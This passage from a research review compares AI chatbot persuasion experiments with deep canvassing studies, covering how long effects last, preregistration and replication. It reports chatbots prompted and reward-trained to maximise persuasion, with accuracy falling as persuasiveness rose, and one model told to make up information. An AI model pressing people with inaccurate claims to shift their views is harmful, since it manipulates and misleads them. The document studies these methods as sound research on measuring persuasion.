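| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% |
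| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Teacher's video | 5 weeks | 0.349 scale points | 0.196 scale points | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbots for Harris or Trump | 41 days | About 3 points | Not distinguishable from zero | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Humans | 5–10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

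The last two rows come from the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the team contacted everyone from its three attitude experiments, and 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the total, rated their views again. At least ten months had passed for most of them. The 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some of the effect had almost certainly lasted. The interval for the human persuaders was −1.1 to 1.9, which includes zero.

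In the follow-up survey, AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. The team had not preregistered the follow-up. They found no difference in return rates between the AI and human groups, and their conclusion held when they allowed for differential attrition.

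These figures show that at least some of the measured effect was real, but not how much. People moved 12.9 points immediately after talking to the AI, and 1.9 of those points remained. The other 11 could be genuine changes of mind that wore off, answers that people never meant, or a mixture. Real persuasion usually fades too, so a large drop is not evidence of a demand effect.

The effect in Miami showed no obvious decline over three months, but this doesn't establish that deep canvassing has more lasting effects than AI persuasion. Broockman and Kalla took their first measurement after three days, so if half the effect had disappeared by the next morning, their surveys would not have shown it. The AI studies first measure attitudes within minutes, when the effect is presumably at its peak, so the percentage of that effect remaining later is bound to look lower. To compare the two fairly,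 AI researchers would also have to measure attitudes after about three days.

The AI follow-ups were also less separate from the conversation than the Miami surveys were. In the 2026 follow-up, people answered the same three questions about each issue they had discussed. Many had probably forgotten the details after ten months, but after one month the familiar questions could remind them of the chatbot.

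AI researchers could copy the Miami design at modest cost. They could put the important questions in a long survey on many subjects, invite people to the chat several days later as if it were a separate study, and send the follow-up as part of the original survey series. They would have to postpone the debriefing, in which researchers explain the study's real purpose, until after the follow-up. Participants in the petition experiments learned the purpose at the end of the session, which would spoil a disguised follow-up.

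### How much of the effect on American voters lasted

The table gives two percentages for the Lin study because the team calculated persistence in two ways. Vargiu and Nai wrote that roughly one-third of the effect persisted after a month, which they took as an answer to critics who suspected that the initial changes were volatile. A referee in the *Peer Review File* also cites about 34% after 41 days.

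Lin and colleagues based that figure on changes in individual participants' preferences, not on a comparison of the two randomly assigned groups. They measured how far each person had moved from their pre-chat rating immediately after the chat and again at the follow-up. They then estimated how strongly the first change predicted the second, adjusting for the pre-chat rating. The coefficient was 0.34, meaning that someone who had moved 10 points further than another person right after the chat was, on average, 3.4 points further from their starting point a month later. When the team assumed that the 16% who did not return had fully reverted to their original view, the coefficient fell to 0.25.

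When the team compared the groups directly, as in an ordinary experiment, the difference in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and not statistically distinguishable from zero. People assigned the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the corresponding effect on voting for Trump was 0.04 points.

Lin and colleagues prefer the first method because it is better at detecting small effects. They simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and rate of decay, in all of which part of the effect persisted. The first method gave a significant result in 85% of the combinations, compared with 41% for the direct comparison. They acknowledge that the first method is correlational but consider serious confounding unlikely because the first two ratings were only minutes apart.

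But their simulations assume that the first two ratings are free of random error. Suppose someone whose real preference is 70 carelessly drags the slider to 60 before the chat, then gives 70 both after the chat and a month later. The chatbot had no effect, but the method records a 10-point change that persisted completely.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Imagine that nobody is persuaded, and that each rating is the person's fixed opinion plus an independent random error. If the variance of the errors is one-tenth of the variance in opinions, the coefficient will be

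1 ÷ (2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.48,

so the method would report that nearly half of a nonexistent effect had lasted.

The chatbots had a real immediate effect, so the model exaggerates the problem. How much random error distorted the 0.34 figure depends on how much of the immediate movement was error, which is hard to know from one rating before the chat and one after it. The direct comparison avoids this weakness because careless answers should be equally common in both groups. Its result is consistent with a third of the effect lasting or none of it lasting. The other studies provide stronger evidence that AI persuasion can last for a month.

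### Opinions and signatures

A sincere and lasting change of opinion may not change what someone does. A referee in the *Peer Review File* raised this concern about Lin and colleagues' work, noting that they had not measured real behavior such as turnout or donations. In New Haven, public records showed whether canvassing affected turnout, but AI persuasion tests rarely have a comparable record of behavior.

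The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most direct test of whether the two kinds of effect go together. The team recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. People rated their support for the petition before and after a conversation that averaged seven minutes, and then could sign it. Control participants talked with an AI about a neutral topic, which was sometimes recycling, as in the Miami canvassing experiment.

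The first experiment had 15 versions of the treatment, made by combining five AI models with three kinds of prompt. The researchers estimated each version's effect on support and its effect on signing. A version's effect on support was a poor guide to its effect on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

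These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they do not show that people whose opinions changed were no more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because they are based on only 15 and 8 data points. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations alone therefore do not rule out a moderate relationship in either experiment, or a strong one in the second.

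The results for individual strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people facts was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people said they learned more from also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and the effect on signing were slightly negative and not significant.

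One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition at the start, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did. A conversation can do little to improve the opinion of someone who already agrees, but it can get that person to act. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings had been too close to the top of the scale to rise, and found that this did not explain the pattern. They had not planned to compare supporters with others, so the result needs confirmation.

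The signing results also suggest that people were partly responding to being asked. All eight strategies increased signing by 16 to 24 points, including some that had no detectable effect on opinion. One would expect this if a direct request from a persistent chatbot were enough to get many already sympathetic people to sign. The signature counts for a campaign either way, but it is not evidence that the person's views have changed.

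Other actions showed smaller effects. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the persuasive AI gave the organization behind the petition about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. They also clicked a button a few more times to raise money for it, although that effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

Participants took all these actions during a paid session, minutes after the conversation, and gave up little by doing so. Measuring actions avoids the problem that people can say one thing and do another, but the effect could still be brief. In the separate donation experiment that compared AI with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect of either persuader on the amount donated.

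## Preregistration and the choices it must fix

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues could have divided participants by age, education or trust in AI as well as by their initial support. With enough divisions, one will show a striking pattern by chance, and a reader who sees only that pattern can't tell how many others the researchers checked. A preregistration shows which comparisons they planned before seeing the results.

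### What a plan fixes

Some preregistrations contain little more than a hypothesis and a sample size. A pre-analysis plan also specifies the outcomes, how the researchers will calculate them, whom they will exclude and which statistical model they will use. Researchers post it in a public registry that records the date. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, consider a plan clear if two programmers working separately could prepare the main variables from it without asking a question and get the same answer.

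Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, and a researcher tests for effects on ten unrelated attitudes, each at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is 23% with five attitudes and 64% with twenty.

Real attitudes tend to be related, so the inflation from measuring ten of them is usually smaller than this. But a researcher can also try different subgroups, control variables and statistical models, and each one tried raises the chance of a lucky result. This can happen without dishonesty because, as Ofosu and Posner describe, people who have seen the results easily convince themselves that the analysis that worked was the right one.

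A preregistration plan can limit false positives by naming one primary outcome, such as an index of several questions. If the researcher needs ten separate tests, the plan can set a stricter threshold for each. Ten independent tests at the 0.5% level have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

In the New Haven dispute, Imai and the original researchers disagreed about whether the control group for telephone calls should include people assigned a visit or a postcard. A plan written before the 1998 election could have settled this when nobody yet knew which answer would make the calls look more effective. The phone bank also mixed up its lists, which a plan would not have prevented.

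A plan also can't show that the data are real, as the fabricated 2014 study made clear, or fix a poor design. If researchers register a plan to ask the same question minutes after a chat, and follow it exactly, their result may still include a demand effect.

### How often researchers follow their plans

Ofosu and Posner examined 195 plans that researchers in political science and economics registered between 2011 and 2016, most of them for field or survey experiments. About 90% had clear hypotheses, and 77% defined the main outcomes clearly enough to prevent later adjustment. But only 25% included a procedure for handling missing values or dropout, and 8% included one for extreme values.

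Some plans listed so many hypotheses that they constrained very little. About 29% had more than 20 hypotheses, and 8% had more than 50. Among plans with more than five, only 29% committed researchers to adjusting for the number of tests.

For 93 of the plans, Ofosu and Posner could compare the plan with a finished paper:

- In 61% of cases, the paper or its appendices reported every primary hypothesis in the plan.
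- The median paper left out a quarter of all registered hypotheses, counting secondary ones.
- In 18% of cases the paper tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and 82% of those papers did not say so.
- In 14 cases the statistical model differed from the registered one. Only one paper mentioned the change.

Some omissions probably happened because editors wanted shorter papers. But a plan is useful only if somebody compares it with the paper, and that seems to happen irregularly. In a 2018 survey by Ofosu and Posner, 39% of researchers who had submitted preregistered work to a journal said a reviewer had mentioned the plan at least once. These figures come from the early years of preregistration, and newer plans may be better.

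*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) collects estimates from five other areas of research, including neuroscience and gambling studies, and concludes that about three-quarters of preregistered studies depart from their plans in at least one way. It argues that a plan researchers feel free to adjust does not control the false positive rate, because that rate depends on what they would have done with different data.

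Some departures from a preregistered plan do much less harm than others. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) shows that the usual statistics become misleading when the decision to report an unplanned result depends on the data. Suppose the true effect is 1 point, the standard error is also 1 point, and researchers report the result only if it is statistically significant. The reported estimates will then average about 2.5 points. The usual statistics remain valid if the researchers changed the analysis because they had overlooked something in the plan, or because of a pilot on a separate sample.

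In one of their examples, a study of sleep among the urban poor, the researchers had planned to measure participants' daily net savings. Many participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, so the researchers decided that deposits were a better measure. The change sounds sensible, but they made it after seeing the data, so a reader should know about it and see both results.

Researchers can disclose changes to a preregistered plan briefly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) has a section on deviations that explains, for instance, why the researchers replaced the planned tests of balance between groups. Broockman and Kalla went further in Miami by registering a new prediction before they changed the wording of their question about the law.

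### Has the practice won?

Broockman told Retraction Watch in 2025 that advance plans were now "pretty universal", while Kalla still saw resistance. The evidence from political science favors Kalla. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, used a language model to classify 91,632 articles published between 2003 and 2023. By 2023, about 35% of papers reporting experiments had a pre-analysis plan. Their introduction gives a figure of 6% without explaining the difference, but neither number is close to universal. About 3% of observational studies that relied on a natural experiment or something similar had a plan. The figures stop two years before Broockman spoke and count only plans that the articles mention.

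Broockman's impression may be accurate for the researchers he works with. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025), a survey of experimental economists, found that 86% had preregistered at least one study. (This is a different Imai from the critic of the New Haven experiment.) Preregistering one study is much less demanding than preregistering every study, though, and respondents disagreed about how much a plan should cover.

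### The extra choices in an AI persuasion test

A canvassing experiment usually has one or two scripts, and rewriting a script means retraining the volunteers. Researchers testing AI persuasion can change the persuader by editing a sentence in its prompt. They can easily try many versions this way, and it is hard for outsiders to know how many they tried.

The 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues best measures how much these choices matter, because the team varied them at random. Its three experiments covered 19 models, 707 political issues and eight persuasion strategies. The third experiment alone had 64 possible versions of the chatbot, each combining one of four models with one of eight strategies, with or without an extra persuasion tool.

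The table shows how the average effect changed with some of these choices. Several of the second figures are approximate because each is the sum of a reported starting point and a reported gain.

| What changed | From | To | Effect on attitudes (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4o | August 2024 | March 2025 | 8.6 → 11.8 |
| Strategy | "Be as persuasive as you can" | Supply facts and evidence | 8.3 → 10.6 |
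| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, Llama models | No | Yes | 7.3 → 9.6 |
| Format, GPT-4o | 200-word message | Conversation | 6.1 → 9.0 |
| Personal information about the participant | Withheld | Supplied | 8.5 → 8.9 |
| Participants counted | Everyone | Those who disagreed at the start | 9.4 → 15.2 |

**The model.** Both chatbots in the first row were called GPT-4o, but they differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. If a plan lists the model only as "GPT-4o", researchers can still choose between versions whose results differ by about three points. That is more than the 1.6-point gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from training a model with ten times as much computing power.

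Researchers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, compared with 27% for prompting. But training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

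**The system prompt and strategy.** The plan should contain the full text of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, because a label such as "deep canvassing" or "storytelling" can describe many different prompts. The British study tested eight strategies using eight particular prompts, and a better-written deep canvassing prompt might have done better. The best strategy also gained more with some models than with others, so results from one model may not apply to the rest.

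**The issues.** People who already agree with a statement have little room to move toward it. The last row of the table shows that the average effect among participants who began by disagreeing was about 60% larger than among participants as a whole. A researcher who picks issues on which most people start out opposed will therefore measure a larger effect from the same chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues began with ten issues that had moderate public support. For the later conversations they assembled 744 statements, partly from the polling company YouGov's website and partly with GPT-4o, then removed those they considered irrelevant, unclear, inappropriate or awkward, which left 697. With so many issues, no single one could determine the result. In a study with three issues, dropping one after seeing the data could change the conclusion.

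Requiring a longer conversation than the British study's two-turn minimum would have given the chatbot more time, but it would also have driven more people away. The comparison with a written message shows that the conversation as a whole added about three points, but not how much each extra turn contributed, because participants chose whether to keep talking.

**Exclusions.** Hackenburg and colleagues removed people who failed a short writing test before assignment. This can't make the groups unequal, but it limits the results to people able and willing to write. After assignment, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out, with some signs that the rate differed between groups. The team reran the analysis assuming that the dropouts had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

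An exclusion rule also has to match the code that applies it, so that readers know which people a study counted. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes two problems with the 2024 study of AI and conspiracy beliefs by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis, and an error in merging files had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, which the journal was still evaluating when it issued the notice. They say the results have the same direction, significance and approximate size. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments, so the central result looks safe.

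A plan should specify whether its target is a number of people or a number of responses, and how the analysis will treat people who take part more than once. Two conversations with the same person give researchers less information than conversations with two different people. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their sample as 76,977 participants in their preprint, accepted manuscript and *Science* abstract. That figure is the sum of the three experiments' samples, so anyone who took part in two of them would count twice. The study also has more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, so some people must have had more than one.

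### What Hackenburg and colleagues had planned

The team preregistered all three experiments and separated planned from unplanned analyses in the article. This separation helps readers judge one of the article's main claims, that larger models are not necessarily much more persuasive once developers have each trained them in their own way.

The planned analysis combined all the models and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 1.59 points. In an unplanned analysis, the team then split the models into two groups. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, all in the same way. Among those trained by their developers, it was only 0.32, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The split is reasonable, because developers' training methods differ and could hide the effect of size. But the interval includes the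 other group's gain, so the result is weak evidence that size no longer matters among leading models.

The evidence linking facts to persuasion is stronger. The team had planned to test whether strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and found that each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Because the team assigned the prompts at random, the strategies caused the differences in persuasion. But the strategies changed more than the number of claims, so the claims may not explain all of the gain.

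### More persuasive and less accurate

The choice of prompt also affected the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the prompt called for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt in both experiments that included it.

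Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by a smaller amount, about 2 percentage points. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

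Researchers who intend to choose among prompts should preregister accuracy as an outcome. Otherwise they can report the persuasion score of the most effective prompt and omit its effect on accuracy.

### Typical effect or worst case

A plan for an AI persuasion test also has to say whether the researchers want to measure the typical effect or the worst case. The typical effect is how far people move when they talk with the kind of chatbot they are likely to meet. The worst case is how far a determined person could move them by choosing the best model, prompt and training.

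Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect of 9.4 points across all the chatbot versions they tested. For the versions they expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

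To find the strongest versions, the team trained a statistical model on part of the data and used it to predict the results in the rest. It then reported the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Keeping the two parts separate prevents the common error of using the same data to pick the best version and to estimate its effect. Suppose eight prompts all have a true effect of 8 points, and a pilot measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The top prompt will appear to have an effect of about 9.4 points, on average, only because it was the luckiest. In a new test on other people, the extra 1.4 points will disappear, on average.

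A pilot on separate people therefore solves the statistical problem that Sarfati and Vilfort describe, but it does not make the result typical. If researchers try 30 prompts in a pilot and use the best one in the main experiment, they will get a valid estimate of that prompt's effect but learn little about chatbots whose instructions nobody has tuned for persuasion.

Canvassing researchers face less of a conflict here. The organizations behind the 2018 immigration experiment spent six weeks improving their script beforehand, and a campaign that wants to copy their success can use the same script, so voters will hear the tuned version. With AI, the people who tune a prompt in a laboratory may have entirely different goals from the companies whose chatbots the public uses every day.

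Even the 9.4-point average is not typical of everyday use, because the researchers told every chatbot in the treatment groups to persuade and trained some of them to do so. To estimate a typical effect, a plan would have to define the chatbots and instructions that people encounter and specify how to sample from them. Tuning the prompt would then be a mistake, because it would replace the ordinary prompt with an unusually good one.

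When a test is meant to measure the worst case, too little tuning is a greater danger than too much. A researcher who tries one plain prompt and finds a small effect has not shown that the model is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues think their reward model could have done better if it had been able to choose among strategies, not just among replies written under the same strategy, so even 15.9 points may understate how persuasive the models they tested can be. The plan for such a test should state how many prompts the researchers will try, what training they will use and when they will stop searching, because a small effect is evidence of a low worst case only if they searched hard for a larger one.

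## Replication and null results

A study can follow its plan exactly and still get a lucky result, and the surest way to check is to run it again. In Miami, Broockman and Kalla found that conversations about transgender people had a large effect, but canvassers reached only 501 voters, all in one county. Later experiments found smaller effects and one subject on which the method failed completely. They also helped identify which parts of the conversation matter.

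### Smaller effects in larger experiments

Kalla and Broockman preregistered their next three field experiments, which were much larger. In total, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven U.S. locations. One was the immigration experiment in which conversations without stories had no effect. Those with stories made voters less hostile to unauthorized immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. In the other two experiments, conversations about transgender people again reduced prejudice.

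The Miami effect looks several times larger. Conversations there raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points out of 100. In the national survey that LaCour apparently copied, ratings of gay people had a standard deviation of about 28.5 points. If ratings of transgender people vary about as much, the Miami effect was roughly 0.35 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the questions and subjects differ.

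Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. About 400 people answered each Miami follow-up. If their answers were as stable as those in the abortion canvassing study, where a baseline index accounted for 81% of the variation, the standard error was about

2 ÷ √400 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.044

standard deviations. An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. A study of this size would therefore miss a true effect of 0.08 more than half the time, and would overstate it whenever it found it. The Miami estimate was far above the threshold, so luck probably explains only part of the gap. The canvassers may also have been unusually good, or the voters unusually open to the subject.

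In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) pooled six canvassing experiments, including the Miami one, to test whether canvassers more easily persuade people of their own race, gender or age. They also surveyed academics and campaign professionals, 80% of whom expected a shared race to help. A shared race made almost no difference (0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028). The average effect of the conversations was about 0.10 standard deviations.

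That average may be slightly too high because it uses the first survey after each conversation, when effects tend to be largest, and leaves out an abortion canvass that did not work.

### A canvass that changed nothing

In 2015, volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center visited neighborhoods in Los Angeles County that had voted against expanding access to abortion. They wanted to increase support for legal abortion and reduce stigma toward women who have had abortions. Conversations lasted about ten minutes, and canvassers asked voters to talk about mistakes they had made in their own relationships. Broockman and colleagues tried out their four recommended practices in this experiment. Canvassers reached about 450 of the 1,982 people who took the baseline survey.

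The conversations had no detectable effect on views of abortion policy or on stigma, either one week or five weeks later. The confidence intervals ruled out benefits larger than about 0.05 standard deviations, which is less than the effect on attitudes toward immigrants, so the null result doesn't just reflect a small sample. A conventional design with the same precision would have required volunteers to reach about 46,000 voters, which at their pace would have taken more than a decade.

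The script included ten minutes of conversation and personal stories, so those are not always enough. We can't tell from the experiment whether the topic or the choice of story was the problem. Immigration canvassers asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, which may lead more naturally to sympathy for someone else than a question about the voter's own mistakes.

This null result makes the positive results a little more credible. As in the successful experiments, voters answered several surveys and met a friendly canvasser in between. If that were enough to produce a demand effect, it should have produced one here.

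### Tests by other researchers

Broockman was an author of all eight experiments in the 2024 analysis, six of them canvasses and two of them studies of video calls between Democrats and Republicans. The team searched for every suitable experiment, but included only those that paired the people talking at random or nearly at random and recorded their demographics, so it may have excluded relevant work by others. Even so, independent tests of deep canvassing appear to be scarce.

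The clearest one took place in Los Angeles County. *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, a doctoral dissertation by Brock-Petroshius, describes more than 1,400 deep canvassing conversations about a proposal to reduce the number of people in jail. Canvassers talked with registered voters in majority-white neighborhoods who had already joined a survey panel. They explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal legal system in half of the persuasive conversations and did not mention race in the other half. The control group had a placebo conversation.

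The resulting article, *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), reports that both versions increased support for the proposal and similar policies one week later. The effects held up less well after voters saw an opposing message and after six months. In Miami, the effect on support for the law survived an opposing ad and was still present six weeks later. The independent evidence therefore supports the claim that deep canvassing persuades people at first, but gives weaker support to the claim that the change lasts.

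### Stories and listening

Deep canvassers tell stories and listen without judging, and earlier experiments could not separate the effects of the two. *Listen for a change?*, a 2025 study by a team that included Broockman and Kalla, separated them in an experiment with 1,485 Americans. A trained professional canvasser talked with each participant about unauthorized immigration in a video call of about ten minutes. The researchers randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser listened particularly attentively and without judgment.

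The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but it did not make the story more persuasive. The experiment does not show how much the voter's own story contributes.

A separate team reached a compatible result in *Harmony in Political Discourse* (2025). Across its studies, good listening consistently made people more open to their political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. This is weaker evidence about real conversations because in one of the studies, 741 people watched a video of a listener and imagined talking to that person.

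The experiments give little reason to think that listening itself changes minds. A campaign might still want its canvassers to listen well, since people who dislike a canvasser may end the conversation before the story begins.

### Forty-nine experiments on campaign contact

Most political canvassing tries to win votes for a candidate. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own to estimate how well this works in the United States. Their best estimate was that mail, calls and visits have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. For contact in the last two months before the vote, their best guess was that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

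Kalla and Broockman ran new experiments because the existing evidence on personal contact was poor. Eight earlier studies of calls and visits near an election gave an average effect of −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. The new experiments, run with the national canvassing organization Working America, used much the same design as in Miami and made the evidence about ten times as precise. With them included, the average effect of personal contact close to an election was 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

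Bad canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. Opposing campaigns canceling each other out does not explain it either, because the experiments assigned individual voters at random, and an opponent who did not know the assignments could not have targeted only the treatment group.

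Four studies also measured how the effect changed as an election approached. The table gives the estimated effects on support for the campaign's candidate, in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
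| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The last Ohio figure is less reliable than the rest because it comes from a comparison of changes over time, without random assignment. The pattern suggests that a campaign that tests its message in the summer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the message will win votes in November.

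Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what voters already know. Close to a general election, most people have heard the main arguments and can rely on the candidates' party labels. Campaign contact did have an effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on those labels.

They also found a few possible exceptions in general elections. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its views. Many of them mistakenly thought their Republican senator consistently supported abortion rights, and letters correcting the mistake changed some of their votes. Few campaigns have such a useful fact to reveal, and most voters do not answer the surveys needed to identify whom to tell.

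### Reconciling deep canvassing with the zero

The deep canvassing experiments and the 49 studies differ in subject and timing. Deep canvassers talked about groups of people and policies, usually without a candidate or party label. Most of the candidate studies measured opinions shortly before an election, when both sides were campaigning.

The conversations differed too. Working America's canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. This is closer to the arguments-only version of the immigration conversation, which had no effect, than to the version with stories.

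But the lack of stories can't be the whole explanation. Working America's ordinary approach succeeded in the Philadelphia primary and, briefly, in Ohio in August. The same Ohio program stopped working by the fall, which suggests that timing and party loyalty mattered. The abortion canvass failed even though it used personal stories and addressed a policy issue rather than a candidate. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to send deep canvassers to argue for a candidate in the last weeks of a general election, which none of these experiments did.

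Lin and colleagues' American experiment with chatbots fits the pattern for early contact. They ran it about two months before the presidential election, and 41 days later they could no longer detect the initial shift in candidate preference. The much larger effects they found for a Massachusetts ballot measure also fit, because ballot measures have no party label. Their results from Canada and Poland fit less well, because those were also national elections, yet the chatbots moved people about three times as far as in the American presidential race. All 49 studies of campaign contact took place in the United States, where party loyalty may be a stronger barrier to persuasion.

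### Unpublished experiments

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, so the published average overstates the true effect. When Kalla and Broockman contacted other researchers for their analysis, they learned of at least five other experiments that had found no effect and had not been written up. Their conclusion that the average effect is zero is fairly safe from this bias, because more null results would not change it.

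Overlooked null results are a bigger problem for a body of research that reports positive effects. The null result on abortion was published, but as a demonstration in an article about research methods, so someone looking for evidence on deep canvassing could easily miss it.

Campaigns run many experiments that outsiders never see. They have reason to hide failures, which are embarrassing, as well as successes, which are useful to the other side. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by obtaining a complete archive from Swayable, a company that tests political ads and whose contracts let it share the data with academics whatever the results. The archive covered 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, in which about 500,000 people watched 617 video ads or an unrelated public service announcement. All the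 ads supported Democrats or opposed Republicans.

With nothing left out, the average effect on how people said they would vote was still positive:

| Elections | Average effect (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These were survey experiments that measured opinions immediately after people watched an ad, so they do not contradict the estimate of zero from field experiments. Hewitt and colleagues expect the ads to have much smaller effects outside a survey. Swayable also kept incomplete records of who dropped out, but the researchers checked for differential attrition where they could and concluded that it was not a serious source of error.

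The archive also counts against general theories of persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants record features of each ad, such as its tone, speaker and whether it offered facts. These features explained little of the difference between strong and weak ads, and those associated with stronger effects in 2018 did not predict stronger effects in 2020. A persuasion technique can therefore fail in a later study even if the original finding was correct, because the voters and the political situation have changed.

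No comparable archive covers AI persuasion. AI developers, like campaigns, can run tests privately and choose which to release, so readers cannot tell how the published results compare with the unpublished ones.

### What counts as repeating an AI study

Researchers can repeat an AI persuasion test in several ways, and each one answers a different question.

| What researchers repeat | What they can learn | What remains unknown |
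|---|---|---|
| The analysis, using the original data | Whether the code and calculations support the published result | Whether other people would respond the same way |
| The study, using the same model and prompt | Whether the result depended on luck or on the original participants | Whether newer models have the same effect |
| The study, using a newer model | Whether the finding still applies | Why the result changed, if it did |

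Nai and Vargiu reran Lin and colleagues' analysis when they checked the code for *Nature*. Brendan Nyhan and his students went further with the study of AI and conspiracy beliefs and repeated it with new participants, so the errors in the original study's published data could not have affected their results.

Two participants rarely read the same words, even from the same model. Argyle and colleagues treat this as an advantage. In their experiments, the messages kept the same basic content, goal and tone while the wording varied, so the results did not depend on a researcher's choice of one message. Canvassing conversations vary too, and 230 canvassers with the same script will each have a different version. To replicate either kind of study, researchers repeat the script or prompt and the instructions for using it.

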